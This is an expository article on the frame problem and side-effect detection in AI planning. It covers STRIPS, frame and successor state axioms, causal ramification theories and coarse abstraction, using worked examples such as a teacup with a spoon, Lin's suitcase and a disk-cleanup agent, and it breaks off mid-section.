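# The frame problem and the detection of side effects in AI agent planning

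## What are the frame problem, side effects and levels of abstraction?

In artificial intelligence, the frame problem is how a program can represent what an action changes and what it leaves the same without a separate statement for everything that stays the same. An action changes a few things and leaves nearly everything else as it was, so those statements would be numerous. McCarthy and Hayes named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). From 1978 on, philosophers broadened it to ask how any thinker can tell which consequences of an action deserve attention.

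The frame problem has practical consequences for planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a course of action before it acts. A planner uses a description of the world, which is always incomplete. Anything the description omits can change while the plan runs, and the plan will not show that change.

### Planning problems and STRIPS actions

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* traces this formulation to a 1966 technical report by Herbert Simon. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses δ(s, a) for the state that results from performing action a in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions π for which δ(s₀, π)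 is a goal state, where s₀ is the starting state. In this classical setting, each action has one certain outcome, and only the agent's actions change the state.

McCarthy and Hayes defined a "situation" as the complete state of the universe at an instant. They noted that nobody will ever describe a situation completely, so we can only state facts about it. For facts that vary between situations, they introduced the term "fluent", meaning a function that takes a situation and returns a value, usually true or false. For example, "the cup is in the cupboard" is a fluent. In the simplest planners, a state is the set of fluents that are true in it, and any fluent missing from the set is treated as false.

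Suppose a household robot has to move a teacup with a spoon in it from an open cupboard to the table. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses much the same scene.) The goal is a single fluent, cup-on-table.

The standard way to write down the robot's actions comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built for the institute's robot around 1970. A STRIPS action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, a delete list of fluents that stop being true, and an add list of fluents that become true. For taking the cup out of the cupboard:

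- Preconditions: cupboard-open, hand-empty, cup-in-cupboard
- Delete list: hand-empty, cup-in-cupboard
- Add list: holding-cup

If the preconditions hold in s, the next state is

δ(s, a) = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

In words: remove the delete list, add the add list, keep everything else. Applied to the kitchen, the rule gives this:

| Fluent | Before | After, by the rule | After, in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
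| cupboard-open | true | true | true |
| hand-empty | true | false | false |
| cup-in-cupboard | true | false | false |
| holding-cup | false | true | true |
| spoon-in-cup | true | true | true |
| spoon-in-cupboard | true | true | **false** |

Five of the six rows are right. The last is wrong because whoever wrote the action was thinking about cups and left spoon-in-cupboard off the delete list. The predicted state now has the spoon both in the cupboard and in a cup that has been taken out of it. The update rule does not detect this conflict. If a later step sends the robot back to the cupboard for a spoon, the step's preconditions will hold in the model even though the spoon is no longer there.

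Adding spoon-in-cupboard to the delete list would not properly fix the model, because the spoon leaves the cupboard only if it is in the cup, and a plain delete list cannot express conditions. The model lacks a general law that McCarthy and Hayes had already written down: if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, dealt with a related case. Their program could derive from the positions of two boxes that the boxes were next to each other, and that derived fact had to be removed when either box moved. So they stored each derived fact with the basic facts it depended on, and treated it as valid only while all of those remained in the model. The same method would work for the spoon if the designer had recorded its place in the cupboard as derived from the cup's place, not as a basic fact.

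### The frame problem and its neighbours

A rule that keeps too many facts is still more practical than stating every non-change separately. McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a number and then dials it will end up in conversation. The proof failed because their premises did not guarantee that the caller still had the telephone after consulting the phone book, or that the other party was still at home. They added these non-changes by hand, admitted that the additions were ad hoc, and noted that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write mn such conditions. A kitchen with 50 actions and 1,000 fluents could need close to 50,000 of them, nearly all like "picking up the cup does not change the colour of the teapot".

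The frame problem gets its name from one solution they proposed, which was to attach a number of fluents to a "frame", state which of them an action changes, and presume the rest unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an early technical note on the STRIPS program, adopted that convention for a practical reason. In an earlier theorem-proving system by Cordell Green, the program might have to prove again, every time the robot moved, that a box it had not touched was still where it had been. The convention is one version of what researchers call the law of inertia, the default assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless there is information that something changes it.

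The frame problem, in its technical sense, is how to state in logic what actions change without listing everything they leave unchanged. It is closely related to two other problems. The ramification problem is how to account for indirect effects, which follow from an action's direct effects through the laws of the domain. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition an action needs to work.

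McCarthy and Hayes also used their phone call to illustrate the last of these. The call could fail because the page is missing from the book, the caller is blind, someone has inked out the number, or the company printed it wrongly. They gave seven such obstacles and remarked that one can think of as many more as one likes. For the robot, the cup may be stuck to the shelf paper or have a cracked handle.

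An omitted precondition tends to be easier to notice than an omitted ramification. If the cup is stuck to the shelf, the robot plainly fails to get it. If the spoon moves with the cup, the cup still reaches the table and the goal test succeeds. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, note that in deployed systems, effects that stop an agent from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify, while effects that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to identify at design time.

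Philosophers use the term more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first significant discussion in the philosophical literature was Daniel Dennett's in 1978. Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can act and still keep them roughly accurate. This is the epistemological frame problem of how an agent can tell which consequences of an action are relevant without considering them all. According to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved, but the epistemological one is still a threat to some theories of mind. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, finds the philosophers' versions only superficially related to the original problem. Lormand also reports that Hayes himself and the AI researcher Drew McDermott protested that these versions had nothing to do with the original.

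The protest is partly justified. A formal solution gives a program an efficient way to carry facts forward, and it was never meant to settle which facts the program should contain. But the cup example shows why people keep treating the two problems as one. The spoon's row in the table is wrong even though the technical convention is sound, because nobody judged the spoon relevant when writing the action.

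### Side effects, unforeseen and disregarded

Klassen and colleagues define a side effect of a plan as any change to the state that results from executing the plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. They formalize this for STRIPS problems, where I is the initial state, G is the goal, π is the plan and δ(I, π) is the state after executing π in I. A fluent f is a side effect if it is true in δ(I, π), was not true in I and does not belong to G. Its negation ¬f is a side effect if f was true in I and is no longer true in δ(I, π).

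The robot's plan is to take the cup and put it on the table. Its side effects include the spoon leaving the cupboard and arriving on the table. They also include the cup leaving the cupboard, since the goal was only for the cup to be on the table. No plan could avoid that effect, and nobody would want it to, so calling something a side effect doesn't imply that it is bad. The definition can also miss effects, because it covers only fluents in the model's vocabulary and compares only the first state with the last. If the robot drops the spoon on the floor and puts it back in the cup, the fall doesn't count as causing a side effect unless the vocabulary includes a fluent for the spoon being clean.

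A side effect is negative when someone has reason to object to it, and the planner's model alone may not be enough to determine who that is. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that finishes its work still holding a screwdriver, which may suit the robot but is a nuisance to everyone else who needs one. Similarly, a spoon on the table is convenient for a person about to stir tea but not for a person reaching into the cupboard for it.

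Suppose the spoon's removal is unwelcome. With the model described so far, the robot did not predict it, so the effect was unforeseen. Correcting the model so that the spoon's location follows the cup's need not change the plan. The goal still covers only the cup, so a plan that moves the spoon achieves it as well as one that leaves the spoon behind, and the shorter plan moves the spoon. The robot now predicts the effect but gives it no weight, so the effect is disregarded rather than unforeseen.

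The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An unforeseen effect calls for a better model, more inference from the existing model, or observation after the fact. A disregarded effect calls for a change to the agent's objective, through a penalty, a constraint or a question to the user. Neither remedy fixes the other problem. A penalty for moving spoons has no effect if the planner's model wrongly predicts that the spoon will stay in the cupboard, and making the model accurate doesn't help if the objective doesn't penalize moving the spoon. Klassen and colleagues, who consider only side effects of underspecified goals, acknowledge that their method needs a representation rich enough to tell, for instance, whether a vase is broken. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) also places the difficulty in the objective. It recommends that when an agent will learn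 the true objective only after a delay, it should stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives.

In real systems, it can be hard to tell whether an agent's model omits a side effect or includes it without a penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and splashes pedestrians. They attribute this to a model of limited scope that does not account for the undesirability of splashing, which leaves open whether the model included the splash at all. Engineers would have to add the splash to the model if it was missing, or a penalty if it was already there. Another of their cases is clearer. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea classified the hair of a woman asleep on the floor as dust and locked onto it, so the harm was surely unforeseen. In the opposite case, an agent can observe that it has scratched a wall but has no information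 that anyone minds.

A program can fail to foresee an effect because its model has no fluent for the thing that changes, in which case no amount of computation will predict it, or because the program never combines facts it already has. The second failure can result from a common shortcut that McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program updates only the parts of the model that the action is known to affect and leaves the rest unchanged. In the kitchen example, the program updates the cup's position and the cupboard's contents but not the spoon's position, although the database may hold everything needed to work out where the spoon went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this failure to that of a novice chess player, who can see the whole board and still misses what a move allows.

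### Coarse and fine descriptions

An abstraction is a description that treats different detailed states, or different sequences of actions, as the same. McCarthy and Hayes gave the example of a gas, whose state is in theory the position and velocity of every particle. In practice, nobody determines these for even one molecule, and people work with pressure and temperature instead. Countless arrangements of particles share the same pressure, and for most purposes it does not matter which one the gas has.

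We can apply the same treatment to the cup example in two ways. One is to drop fluents. Without spoon-in-cup and spoon-in-cupboard, two kitchens that differ only in whether the cup has a spoon in it become the same state. Each true-or-false fluent doubles the number of possible states, so dropping from ten fluents to eight reduces the number from 1,024 to 256.

The other way is to merge actions. A coarse plan might contain the single step fetch(cup), with the precondition cup-in-cupboard and the effect cup-on-table. This is a high-level action. To carry it out the robot must reach in, grasp the handle, lift, withdraw, carry, lower and let go, and a sequence of low-level actions like that is a refinement of fetch(cup). (Putting the spoon fluents back into the model is a different operation, abstraction refinement, which changes the description and not the robot's movements.)

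High-level and low-level are relative terms. Grasping the handle is a low-level action compared with fetch(cup) but a high-level one compared with the motor commands that close the fingers. Even the STRIPS operators were high-level in this sense. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished the operator, which is the description used in planning, from the action routine, which is the program that moves the robot.

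A high-level action usually has several refinements, or sequences of lower-level actions that carry it out. To fetch a cup, the robot can lift it out with the spoon still in it, or first remove the spoon and lay it on the shelf. It can also tilt the cup to clear the shelf above, so that the spoon slides out and lands on the floor. Each sequence achieves cup-on-table, and the coarse plan represents each as fetch(cup), with the same add list and delete list whether the spoon ends up on the table, on the shelf or on the floor.

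## How does a planner decide what an action changes and what it leaves alone?

STRIPS copies every fluent outside an action's add and delete lists into the next state. A planner that reasons in logic has no copying step and can conclude only what its axioms entail. Its axioms must therefore include the assumption that everything else stays the same, which lets us inspect that assumption.

### Frame axioms and their number

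The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with two actions, painting and moving. Under one axiom, an object has colour c after the agent paints it c. Under the other, an object is at position p after the agent moves it to p. Suppose object A is red and in the house, and the agent paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. We expect A to be blue and in the garden. The axioms entail that A is in the garden, but not that it is blue. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every world that satisfies the axioms, and a world where moving an object turns it green satisfies both.

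The example needs two more axioms, which state that an object keeps its colour when the agent moves it and keeps its position when the agent paints it. These are called frame axioms. Two actions and two properties make four pairs, of which two are effects and two need a frame axiom. In larger domains most actions leave most properties alone, so the number of frame axioms comes close to the mn that McCarthy and Hayes gave. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, put the number at about twice that, because each pair needs one axiom for when the fluent is true and another for when it is false. By their count, the kitchen with 50 actions and 1,000 fluents would need close to 100,000 frame axioms.

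Frame axioms would also be easy to get wrong, since many hold only under certain conditions. In one of Brachman and Levesque's examples, dropping an object y leaves x unbroken if x is a different object or is not fragile. Even with these conditions the axiom can fail, because a dropped pan can break the cup it lands on. Schubert (1990) points out in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* that some frame axioms become false when several things can happen at once. For example, a robot that can let go of a box while walking may not be holding the box at the end of its walk.

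### Inertia as a default

The alternative is to state the law of inertia once, as a default that gives way to exceptions. We should be able to conclude that A kept its colour when the agent moved it, without having thought about pots of paint, and then withdraw that conclusion if we learn that the agent moved A into one. Classical logic can't express such a rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding an axiom never removes a conclusion. In the 1980s researchers developed non-monotonic logics to express these defaults. McCarthy's circumscription, for instance, selects the interpretations of the axioms with the fewest exceptions.

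In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott used the Yale shooting problem to show that minimizing change can fail to select the right history. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a turkey. In the history we expect, the gun becomes loaded, nothing changes during the wait, and the turkey dies, which makes two changes. In another history, the gun becomes loaded, then becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason, and the turkey survives, which also makes two changes. Neither history has fewer changes, so the logic cannot conclude that the turkey dies. Within a few years researchers found several repairs, one of which was to specify exactly which actions, under which conditions, can change each fluent.

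Schubert also objects that minimizing change can lead a planner to conclude things it has no evidence for. A robot drops an object that will break if it is fragile, but the robot doesn't know whether it is. It should conclude that the object may or may not break. A method that minimizes change concludes instead that the object did not break and therefore is not fragile. A planner using this method could conclude that a cup is unbreakable just by predicting what would happen if it dropped the cup.

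### Successor state axioms

Schubert's own method builds on a 1987 proposal by Andrew Haas. For each fluent, the designer lists all the actions that could change it. Schubert calls these statements explanation closure axioms because they give a complete set of possible explanations for a change. For example, if a robot stops holding a box, it must have put the box down or dropped it. Walking across the room is neither of those actions, so a robot that walks across the room holding the box still has it afterward.

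In 1991, Raymond Reiter combined them with the effect axioms into a single formula. Brachman and Levesque derive it for any fluent F as follows, where a is an action, s is a situation, and do(a, s) is the situation after performing a in s.

1. Collect everything that can make F true into one condition, γ⁺(a, s), and everything that can make it false into another, γ⁻(a, s). If F is "x is broken", γ⁺ says that a is the dropping of x and x is fragile, or that a is the explosion of a bomb next to x. γ⁻ says that a is the repair of x.
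2. Assume that both conditions are complete. If F was false before a and true afterwards, γ⁺ must have held. If F was true before and false afterwards, γ⁻ must have held.
3. Assume also that no action makes F both true and false, and that actions with different names are different actions.

The result is the successor state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

A fact F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false. For example, a cup is broken after an action if the action was a drop or explosion that breaks it, or if it was already broken and the action did not repair it. Talking on the phone neither breaks nor repairs a cup, so the planner can infer that the cup stays as it was without a separate rule for phone calls.

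This needs one successor state axiom per fluent, one precondition axiom per action, and the axioms that keep action names distinct. For the kitchen, that is 1,050 axioms plus those for the names. The successor state axioms are usually short, because each grows only with the number of actions that affect its fluent, and usually few do. Schubert similarly estimates that explanation closure adds no more than a constant factor to the effect axioms, but admits that the argument is partly empirical, because it depends on how people tend to write effect axioms. The argument would fail if the fluents were chosen awkwardly enough.

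### How a forgotten effect becomes a false belief

Side effects can be missed at step 2 because nothing in the logic checks that γ⁺ and γ⁻ are complete. The designer has to guarantee that they are.

Take the cup and spoon again. Write take(x) for taking x out of the cupboard and put(x) for putting it in. A designer thinking about the spoon will naturally list put(spoon) as the action that brings it into the cupboard and take(spoon) as the action that removes it. The axiom is then

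spoon-in-cupboard(do(a, s)) ≡ a = put(spoon) ∨ (spoon-in-cupboard(s) ∧ a ≠ take(spoon))

The robot now performs take(cup) with the spoon in the cup. The spoon was in the cupboard before, and this action is neither put(spoon) nor take(spoon). The planner therefore proves that the spoon is still in the cupboard, even though the robot has removed it along with the cup.

The same omission has different consequences under the different treatments of non-change:

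| Treatment | Conclusion about the spoon after take(cup) | If a camera then shows no spoon in the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Effect axioms only | None | The model can absorb the new fact |
| Default inertia | Still in the cupboard, barring evidence | The conclusion lapses |
| Successor state axiom | Still in the cupboard | The axioms contradict the observation |

Effect axioms alone are useless for most planning, but here they fail safely, because a planner that cannot prove there is a spoon in the cupboard has to look first or find another plan. With the successor state axiom, it can prove that a later trip to the cupboard will succeed. The contradiction in the last row is at least a sign that the model is wrong, but it appears only if something checks the cupboard.

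The false belief also persists over plans of any length. Successor state axioms allow a procedure called regression, which *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) describes as sound and complete for questions about what holds after a sequence of actions. The program replaces each fluent with the right-hand side of its axiom, one action at a time, until the question is only about the starting situation. Suppose we ask whether the spoon will be in the cupboard after the robot takes the cup, carries it across the room and sets it on the table. Regression reduces this to whether the spoon is in the cupboard now. It is, so the answer is yes, and every step of the procedure is correct.

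Brachman and Levesque list preventing inadvertent omissions as one advantage of generating frame axioms automatically. The procedure does prevent the omission of frame axioms, but if the designer omits an effect, it generates a frame axiom under which the action does not have that effect.

An ordinary-looking axiom can rule out events that don't appear in it. In the delivery model that Banihashemi and colleagues use as an example, a shipment counts as delivered after an action if the action delivered it or if it was delivered already. No action makes this fluent false again, so the model implies that nobody will ever return a parcel. This does no harm in a small illustration about choosing roads, but the designers of a working delivery system would have to notice that the axiom rules out returns.

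Schubert's version of closure is somewhat less strict, because the list of possible explanations need not match the effect axioms. The designer can state that an object breaks only if the robot drops it, and leave open whether a given drop will break it. For the spoon, the closure axiom might be that it leaves the cupboard only if the robot takes out the spoon or some container. After take(cup), the planner could prove neither that the spoon stayed nor that it left. This is better than a false conclusion, but the designer must already have realized that removing a container could move the spoon.

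Such lists also tend to grow. *Explanation Closure* gives the example of a wall that changes colour. In a simple world someone must have painted or papered it, while in a richer one the cause may be spraying, tiling, panelling or decay. The paper argues that a richer world complicates the effect axioms just as much, since real painters run into dried-out paint and brushes of the wrong size, and few people give up effect axioms for that reason. This is a fair comparison between formalisms. For detecting side effects, however, a missing cause of change is a different kind of failure because it is harder to notice than dried-out paint or a cup stuck to the shelf.

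### Indirect effects and the suitcase

So far the designer has had to list every effect under the action that produces it. Many omissions, including the spoon, are indirect effects, and a planner could in principle work these out from general laws. Such a law is usually written as a state constraint, a formula that is true in every possible state. The planner first applies the action's direct effects. If the resulting state violates a constraint, the planner adjusts other fluents until the constraint holds, changing as little as possible.

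Lin (1995) argued in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* that constraints about truth values alone are too weak to determine an action's indirect effects. The standard example is Lin's suitcase, which *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) encodes for an automated solver. The suitcase has two latches and a spring that opens it when both latches are up. It starts closed, with the first latch down and the second up. Someone then flips the first latch.

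The constraint is up₁ ∧ up₂ → open. After the direct effect, both latches are up and the suitcase is still closed, which violates it. There are two minimal repairs:

- The suitcase opens. Compared with the start, up₁ and open have changed.
- The second latch drops. Compared with the start, up₁ and up₂ have changed.

Neither set of changes contains the other, so both states count as minimal. The second state is absurd, because lifting one latch does not push the other down. But the constraint permits it, since "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" is logically equivalent to "if the first latch is up and the suitcase is closed, the second latch is down". Anyone who sees a closed suitcase with its first latch up can use the latter statement to infer that the other latch is down, but the statement doesn't describe what makes latches move.

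The spoon presents the same problem. McCarthy and Hayes's law that containment is transitive implies that the spoon enters the cupboard with its cup, but not that it leaves when the cup is taken out. We need the stronger constraint that, while the spoon is in the cup, it is in the cupboard exactly when the cup is. When the robot takes the cup out, two minimal repairs satisfy this constraint. Either the spoon leaves the cupboard too, or it comes out of the cup and stays on the shelf. A planner working with minimal change can therefore conclude only that the spoon might leave the cupboard, and one that picked the second repair would miss this side effect.

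An early remedy was to sort fluents into those that persist by default and those that follow from others. Putting the latches in the first class and the open suitcase in the second leaves only the right answer. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, argues that some fluents cannot be classified this way. A switch, for example, may move because someone flips it or because a relay moves it.

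The more general remedy is to write down the direction of causation. Lin added a predicate Caused(p, v, s), meaning that something causes fluent p to have value v in situation s. In the suitcase example, both latches being up causes "open" to be true. Nothing causes the second latch to be down, so it stays up.

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, replaced constraints with one-way inference rules. For the suitcase the rule is up₁ ∧ up₂ ⇒ open, and a program may use it only from left to right. If S is the old state, E is the direct effect and C is the set of rules, a state S′ is a possible next state when

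S′ = { L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L }

where L ranges over fluents and their negations, and ⊢_C means "follows by logic and the rules in C". The new state has to consist of exactly what we can derive from the direct effect together with the facts that did not change. Take the state where both latches are up and the suitcase is open. The unchanged fact is up₂, the direct effect is up₁, and the rule yields open, so we recover the whole state. Now take the state where the second latch has dropped. The unchanged fact is that the suitcase is closed and the direct effect is up₁. From these we cannot derive that the second latch is down, because that would mean using the rule backwards. The state fails the test. McCain and Turner also prove that, with ordinary constraints in place of the rules, the same definition gives exactly the results of minimal change, so the improvement comes entirely from the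 direction of the rules.

Thielscher's method works more like a simulation. The program computes the direct effect, treats the result as an intermediate state, and then applies causal relationships one at a time until the state satisfies all constraints. In the kitchen example, one such relationship would be "if the spoon is in the cup, the cup leaving the cupboard causes the spoon to leave the cupboard". The program also keeps a record of the effects so far, because the intermediate state alone can be ambiguous. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they cannot both be closed. If one is closed and someone closes the other, the intermediate state has both closed, whichever was closed first. The switch that was already closed should spring open, and the program needs the record to identify it.

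Thielscher's procedure generates these relationships from the constraints and a list of which fluents can influence which, so the designer does not have to write each one individually. The list supplies the missing causal knowledge. In the spoon example, the list would show that the cup's location can influence the spoon's location but not whether the spoon is in the cup.

Someone also has to decide whether each constraint produces indirect effects or limits which actions are allowed. McCain and Turner describe a kingdom whose emperor allows at most one of two blocks to be yellow. The second block is yellow, and a painter wants to paint the first one yellow. If the decree produces indirect effects, painting the first block changes the colour of the second. If it limits which actions are allowed, the painter cannot go ahead. The same formula expresses both readings, so choosing between them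 requires knowing how decrees and paint work.

Causal rules have exceptions too. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) considers a person who holds the suitcase shut while both latches are up. The rule predicts that the suitcase opens, and blocking that prediction requires representing an action whose only effect is that nothing changes. The paper notes that such actions are themselves subject to the qualification problem. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey of planning by logic programming, points out that an action can have several possible next states once the model includes causal rules. A planner then has to consider the side effects in each possible state.

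### Derived predicates and the cost of removing them

Planning languages have a simpler way to handle some indirect effects. In PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the input format for many planners, a designer can define a derived predicate. Rules determine its value in every state from the basic fluents, and no action adds or deletes it directly. Suppose a rule derives "the spoon is in the cupboard" from "the spoon is in the cup" and "the cup is in the cupboard". Taking out the cup then changes the derived predicate automatically, and the same rule covers every action that moves the cup, including any the designer adds later.

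Derived predicates are computed from basic ones, never the reverse, so the mistake with the latches cannot occur. They also have no inertia of their own, which limits their use. *Answer Set Planning* uses a modified suitcase that is unlocked when both latches are up and locked otherwise. "Locked" can be a derived predicate because the latches determine it at every moment, but "open" in Lin's version cannot, because the suitcase may stay open after someone pushes a latch back down.

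Some planners do not accept derived predicates, so the designer must write the indirect effects into the actions. Thielscher gives the example of an electric circuit in which a main switch serves n sub-circuits, each with its own switch and a bulb that is on when both that switch and the main switch are on. Without causal relationships, the main switch needs a separate action law for every combination of switch positions. This makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, or 2,048 for ten sub-circuits, which 4n causal relationships can replace, or 40 for ten sub-circuits. The reduction depends on each constraint involving only a few fluents, and in the worst case Thielscher's procedure also generates exponentially many relationships.

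An action language with conditional effects would avoid the explosion in this circuit, because each bulb needs only its own condition. Chains of effects are harder to handle. Suppose a spoon may be in a cup, the cup in a bowl, and the bowl in a box, and the robot lifts the outermost container out of the cupboard. The spoon moves if any chain of containment connects it to that container. If the designer writes out each chain separately, three objects that could be intermediate links give 16 possible chains, five give 326, and ten give more than nine million. The designer can avoid these long conditions by adding bookkeeping actions that recompute the derived facts, but these make every plan longer and give the planner more to search. Either way, a new law may require changes to many existing actions, and Thielscher notes that in the worst case the designer has to redefine all of them.

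*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) takes the derived-predicate idea further. Its model contains basic facts and definitions. Actions change only the basic facts, and a reasoner works out the rest without any list of indirect effects or causal rules. A derived fact disappears exactly when every set of basic facts that supports it has lost a member, which generalizes the bookkeeping that STRIPS did for adjacent boxes. If no definition refers back to itself, the program can expand each one until only basic facts remain. The definition of "inside, at any depth" refers to itself, so that guarantee doesn't cover nested containers.

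The method can also lead to false conclusions when knowledge is incomplete. Suppose the program stores the fact that a spoon is in the cup or in the drawer, and then an action makes it false that the spoon is in the cup. The stored fact remains and now implies that the spoon is in the drawer, even though it may have been in the cup before the action.

### How far the technical problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved, but says a full solution must handle concurrent actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. The basic successor state axiom does not meet this standard. Brachman and Levesque note that their version leaves out, among other things, other agents, simultaneous actions and processes such as a bath filling with water. It also cannot represent a coin flip, because the derivation needs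 each action to have definite effects and the effect of a flip is "heads or tails". They think many of these limits can be removed by extending the language, and later work supports this in the cases this section has covered.

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving the representational part of the frame problem, which is how to write the knowledge down briefly. The paper treats the inferential part, which is how to use that knowledge quickly, as a further task. A program that computes the complete next state of the kitchen must still apply 1,000 axioms, mostly to find that nothing has changed. Thielscher's fluent calculus describes an update as a change to the state as a whole, much as STRIPS does. Schubert reaches a compatible result, showing that the STRIPS shortcut of leaving unaffected facts alone is logically sound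 if the right closure axioms are true.

The frame problem, as McCarthy and Hayes posed it, therefore seems to be solved. A designer who has a correct account of what causes what can state it without tens of thousands of frame axioms, and a program can draw the correct conclusions from it. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor object that assuming inertia is reasonable only for some choices of fluents, but designers of particular systems can usually find a choice that works.

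The formalisms in this section assume that the account of causes is correct. Thielscher notes in a footnote that nobody can expect a program to derive an indirect effect if its model contains no hint that the effect could exist. Schubert thought explanation closure was ultimately limited by the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents in a given domain. A careful designer can go through the possibilities for a closed room with one robot, but in a household where other people also use the cupboard, the list of things that can move a spoon has no obvious end. The successor state axiom still requires the designer to give a complete list.

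## Why does planning at a coarse level miss side effects?

Even a designer who managed to list everything that can change each fluent would not want a planner to search in that much detail, because detailed plans are long and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If an agent has 3 choices at each step and a task takes 80 steps, there are 3⁸⁰ (about 1.5 × 10³⁸) possible sequences. A computer checking a billion sequences per second would need more than 10²¹ years to check them all.

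Suppose the agent instead plans 8 abstract steps, again with 3 choices at each, and then works out each step separately as 10 detailed actions. The abstract search covers 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences, and each refinement search covers 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The total is 6,561 + 8 × 59,049 = 478,953 sequences, which a laptop can handle easily.

Richard Korf analysed this saving in 1987, and Bergmann and Wilke explain his analysis in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*. An abstract solution splits a problem of length n into parts of lengths n₁, …, n_k. With b choices per step, the worst-case search falls from bⁿ to b^n₁ + … + b^n_k, and the saving is greatest when the parts are about equally long. The parts must also be independent, so that the planner never has to undo one to finish another. Bergmann and Wilke note that ordinary search is not guaranteed to find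 an abstract solution with independent parts, although experiments have shown gains even with some backtracking.

Independence here means only that the agent can solve each part without interference from the others. Two independent parts can still both use up something that is not in the abstract plan.

### One abstract step with two refinements

A software agent has to bring a server's disk use down from 95% to below 90%. It can delete any combination of a project folder, which takes up 6% of the disk, a cache (4%) and some logs (3%). Deleting the project folder is enough by itself. Without deleting it, the agent has to delete both the cache and the logs. Of the eight combinations, five reach the goal, and four of those include the project folder.

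| | At the start | After deleting the project folder | After deleting the cache and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk use | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| project-exists | true | false | true |
| cache-exists | true | true | false |
| logs-exist | true | true | false |
| disk-ok (use below 90%) | false | true | true |

If freeing space is one item in a longer job, the agent will probably plan with a coarser model. The simplest such model has one fluent, disk-ok, and one action, free-space, which requires disk-ok to be false and makes it true. This model keeps only the last row of the table, so the two outcomes become the same state. A coarse model can lose a side effect in four ways.

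The coarse vocabulary may not include the fluent. Without project-exists, the planner makes no prediction about whether the project folder exists. According to Bergmann and Wilke, most hierarchical planners create abstract levels by dropping sentences from the preconditions and effects of actions, on the assumption that the planner can deal with less relevant details later. Whether the project folder exists is irrelevant to whether the disk has enough space, so by that standard a designer would be right to drop project-exists.

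A coarse model can include a fluent but omit a high-level action's effect on it. Suppose the job continues with a step called build-project, which needs the project folder. The designer adds project-exists to the model as a precondition of that step but doesn't revise the effects of free-space. The model previously made no prediction about the folder, but now the law of inertia implies that the folder still exists after free-space, just as the successor state axiom implied that the spoon stayed in the cupboard. The planner therefore concludes that build-project will run, which is false if the agent freed the space by deleting the folder.

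Refinements of the same step may have different effects, and then no single list of effects is correct for all of them. An agent can carry out free-space by deleting the folder, which makes project-exists false, or by deleting the cache and logs, which does not. The description of free-space is therefore wrong for one of these refinements whether or not it lists project-exists as deleted. The correct effect depends on a choice the agent has not yet made. An agent that prefers short refinements will delete the folder, because that takes one action instead of two.

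Finally, effects that are negligible in each step may add up across steps. Suppose the agent has deleted the cache and logs, which leaves the disk 88% full. Two later steps, build-project and run-tests, each write temporary files that take up 1% of the disk. Either step alone would bring the disk to 89%, so a designer who tests each step from 88% will conclude that neither affects disk-ok. Together they bring it to 90%, which is not below the limit.

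This loss comes from merging many numbers into a few bands, which is often a good way to plan. In an example by Bergmann and Wilke, a planner has to raise a counter from 0 to 8 by adding 1 at a time. They merge the values 0–3 into "low", 4–7 into "medium" and 8–11 into "high". The abstract plan has two steps, low to medium and medium to high, and each refines into four additions. The merging replaces one search for eight actions with two searches for four actions each, but it also lets the counter rise from 4 to 7 without changing the abstract state.

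In the disk example, the goal test would at least reveal that the disk had filled up again. If the quantity is not part of the goal, the loss can go unnoticed. Suppose the server keeps three old backups, and three steps of a plan each delete one to make room. A designer who tests each step with all three backups present will find that it leaves the fluent backup-exists true, but the whole plan deletes every backup and still passes its goal test.

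### What a sound abstraction guarantees

Banihashemi and colleagues worked out conditions under which an agent can rely on conclusions from a coarse model. They start with two action theories, one high-level and one low-level, and a refinement mapping m that connects them. For each high-level action, m gives a low-level program that carries it out, possibly with choices left open. For each high-level fluent, m gives a low-level formula that states when the fluent is true. In their parcel example, the action "deliver" becomes unloading the shipment and then getting a signature, and "delivered" means unloaded and signed. For the disk, the mapping could be

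m(free-space) = (use ≥ 90%)? ; ( delete(project) | delete(cache) ; delete(logs) )

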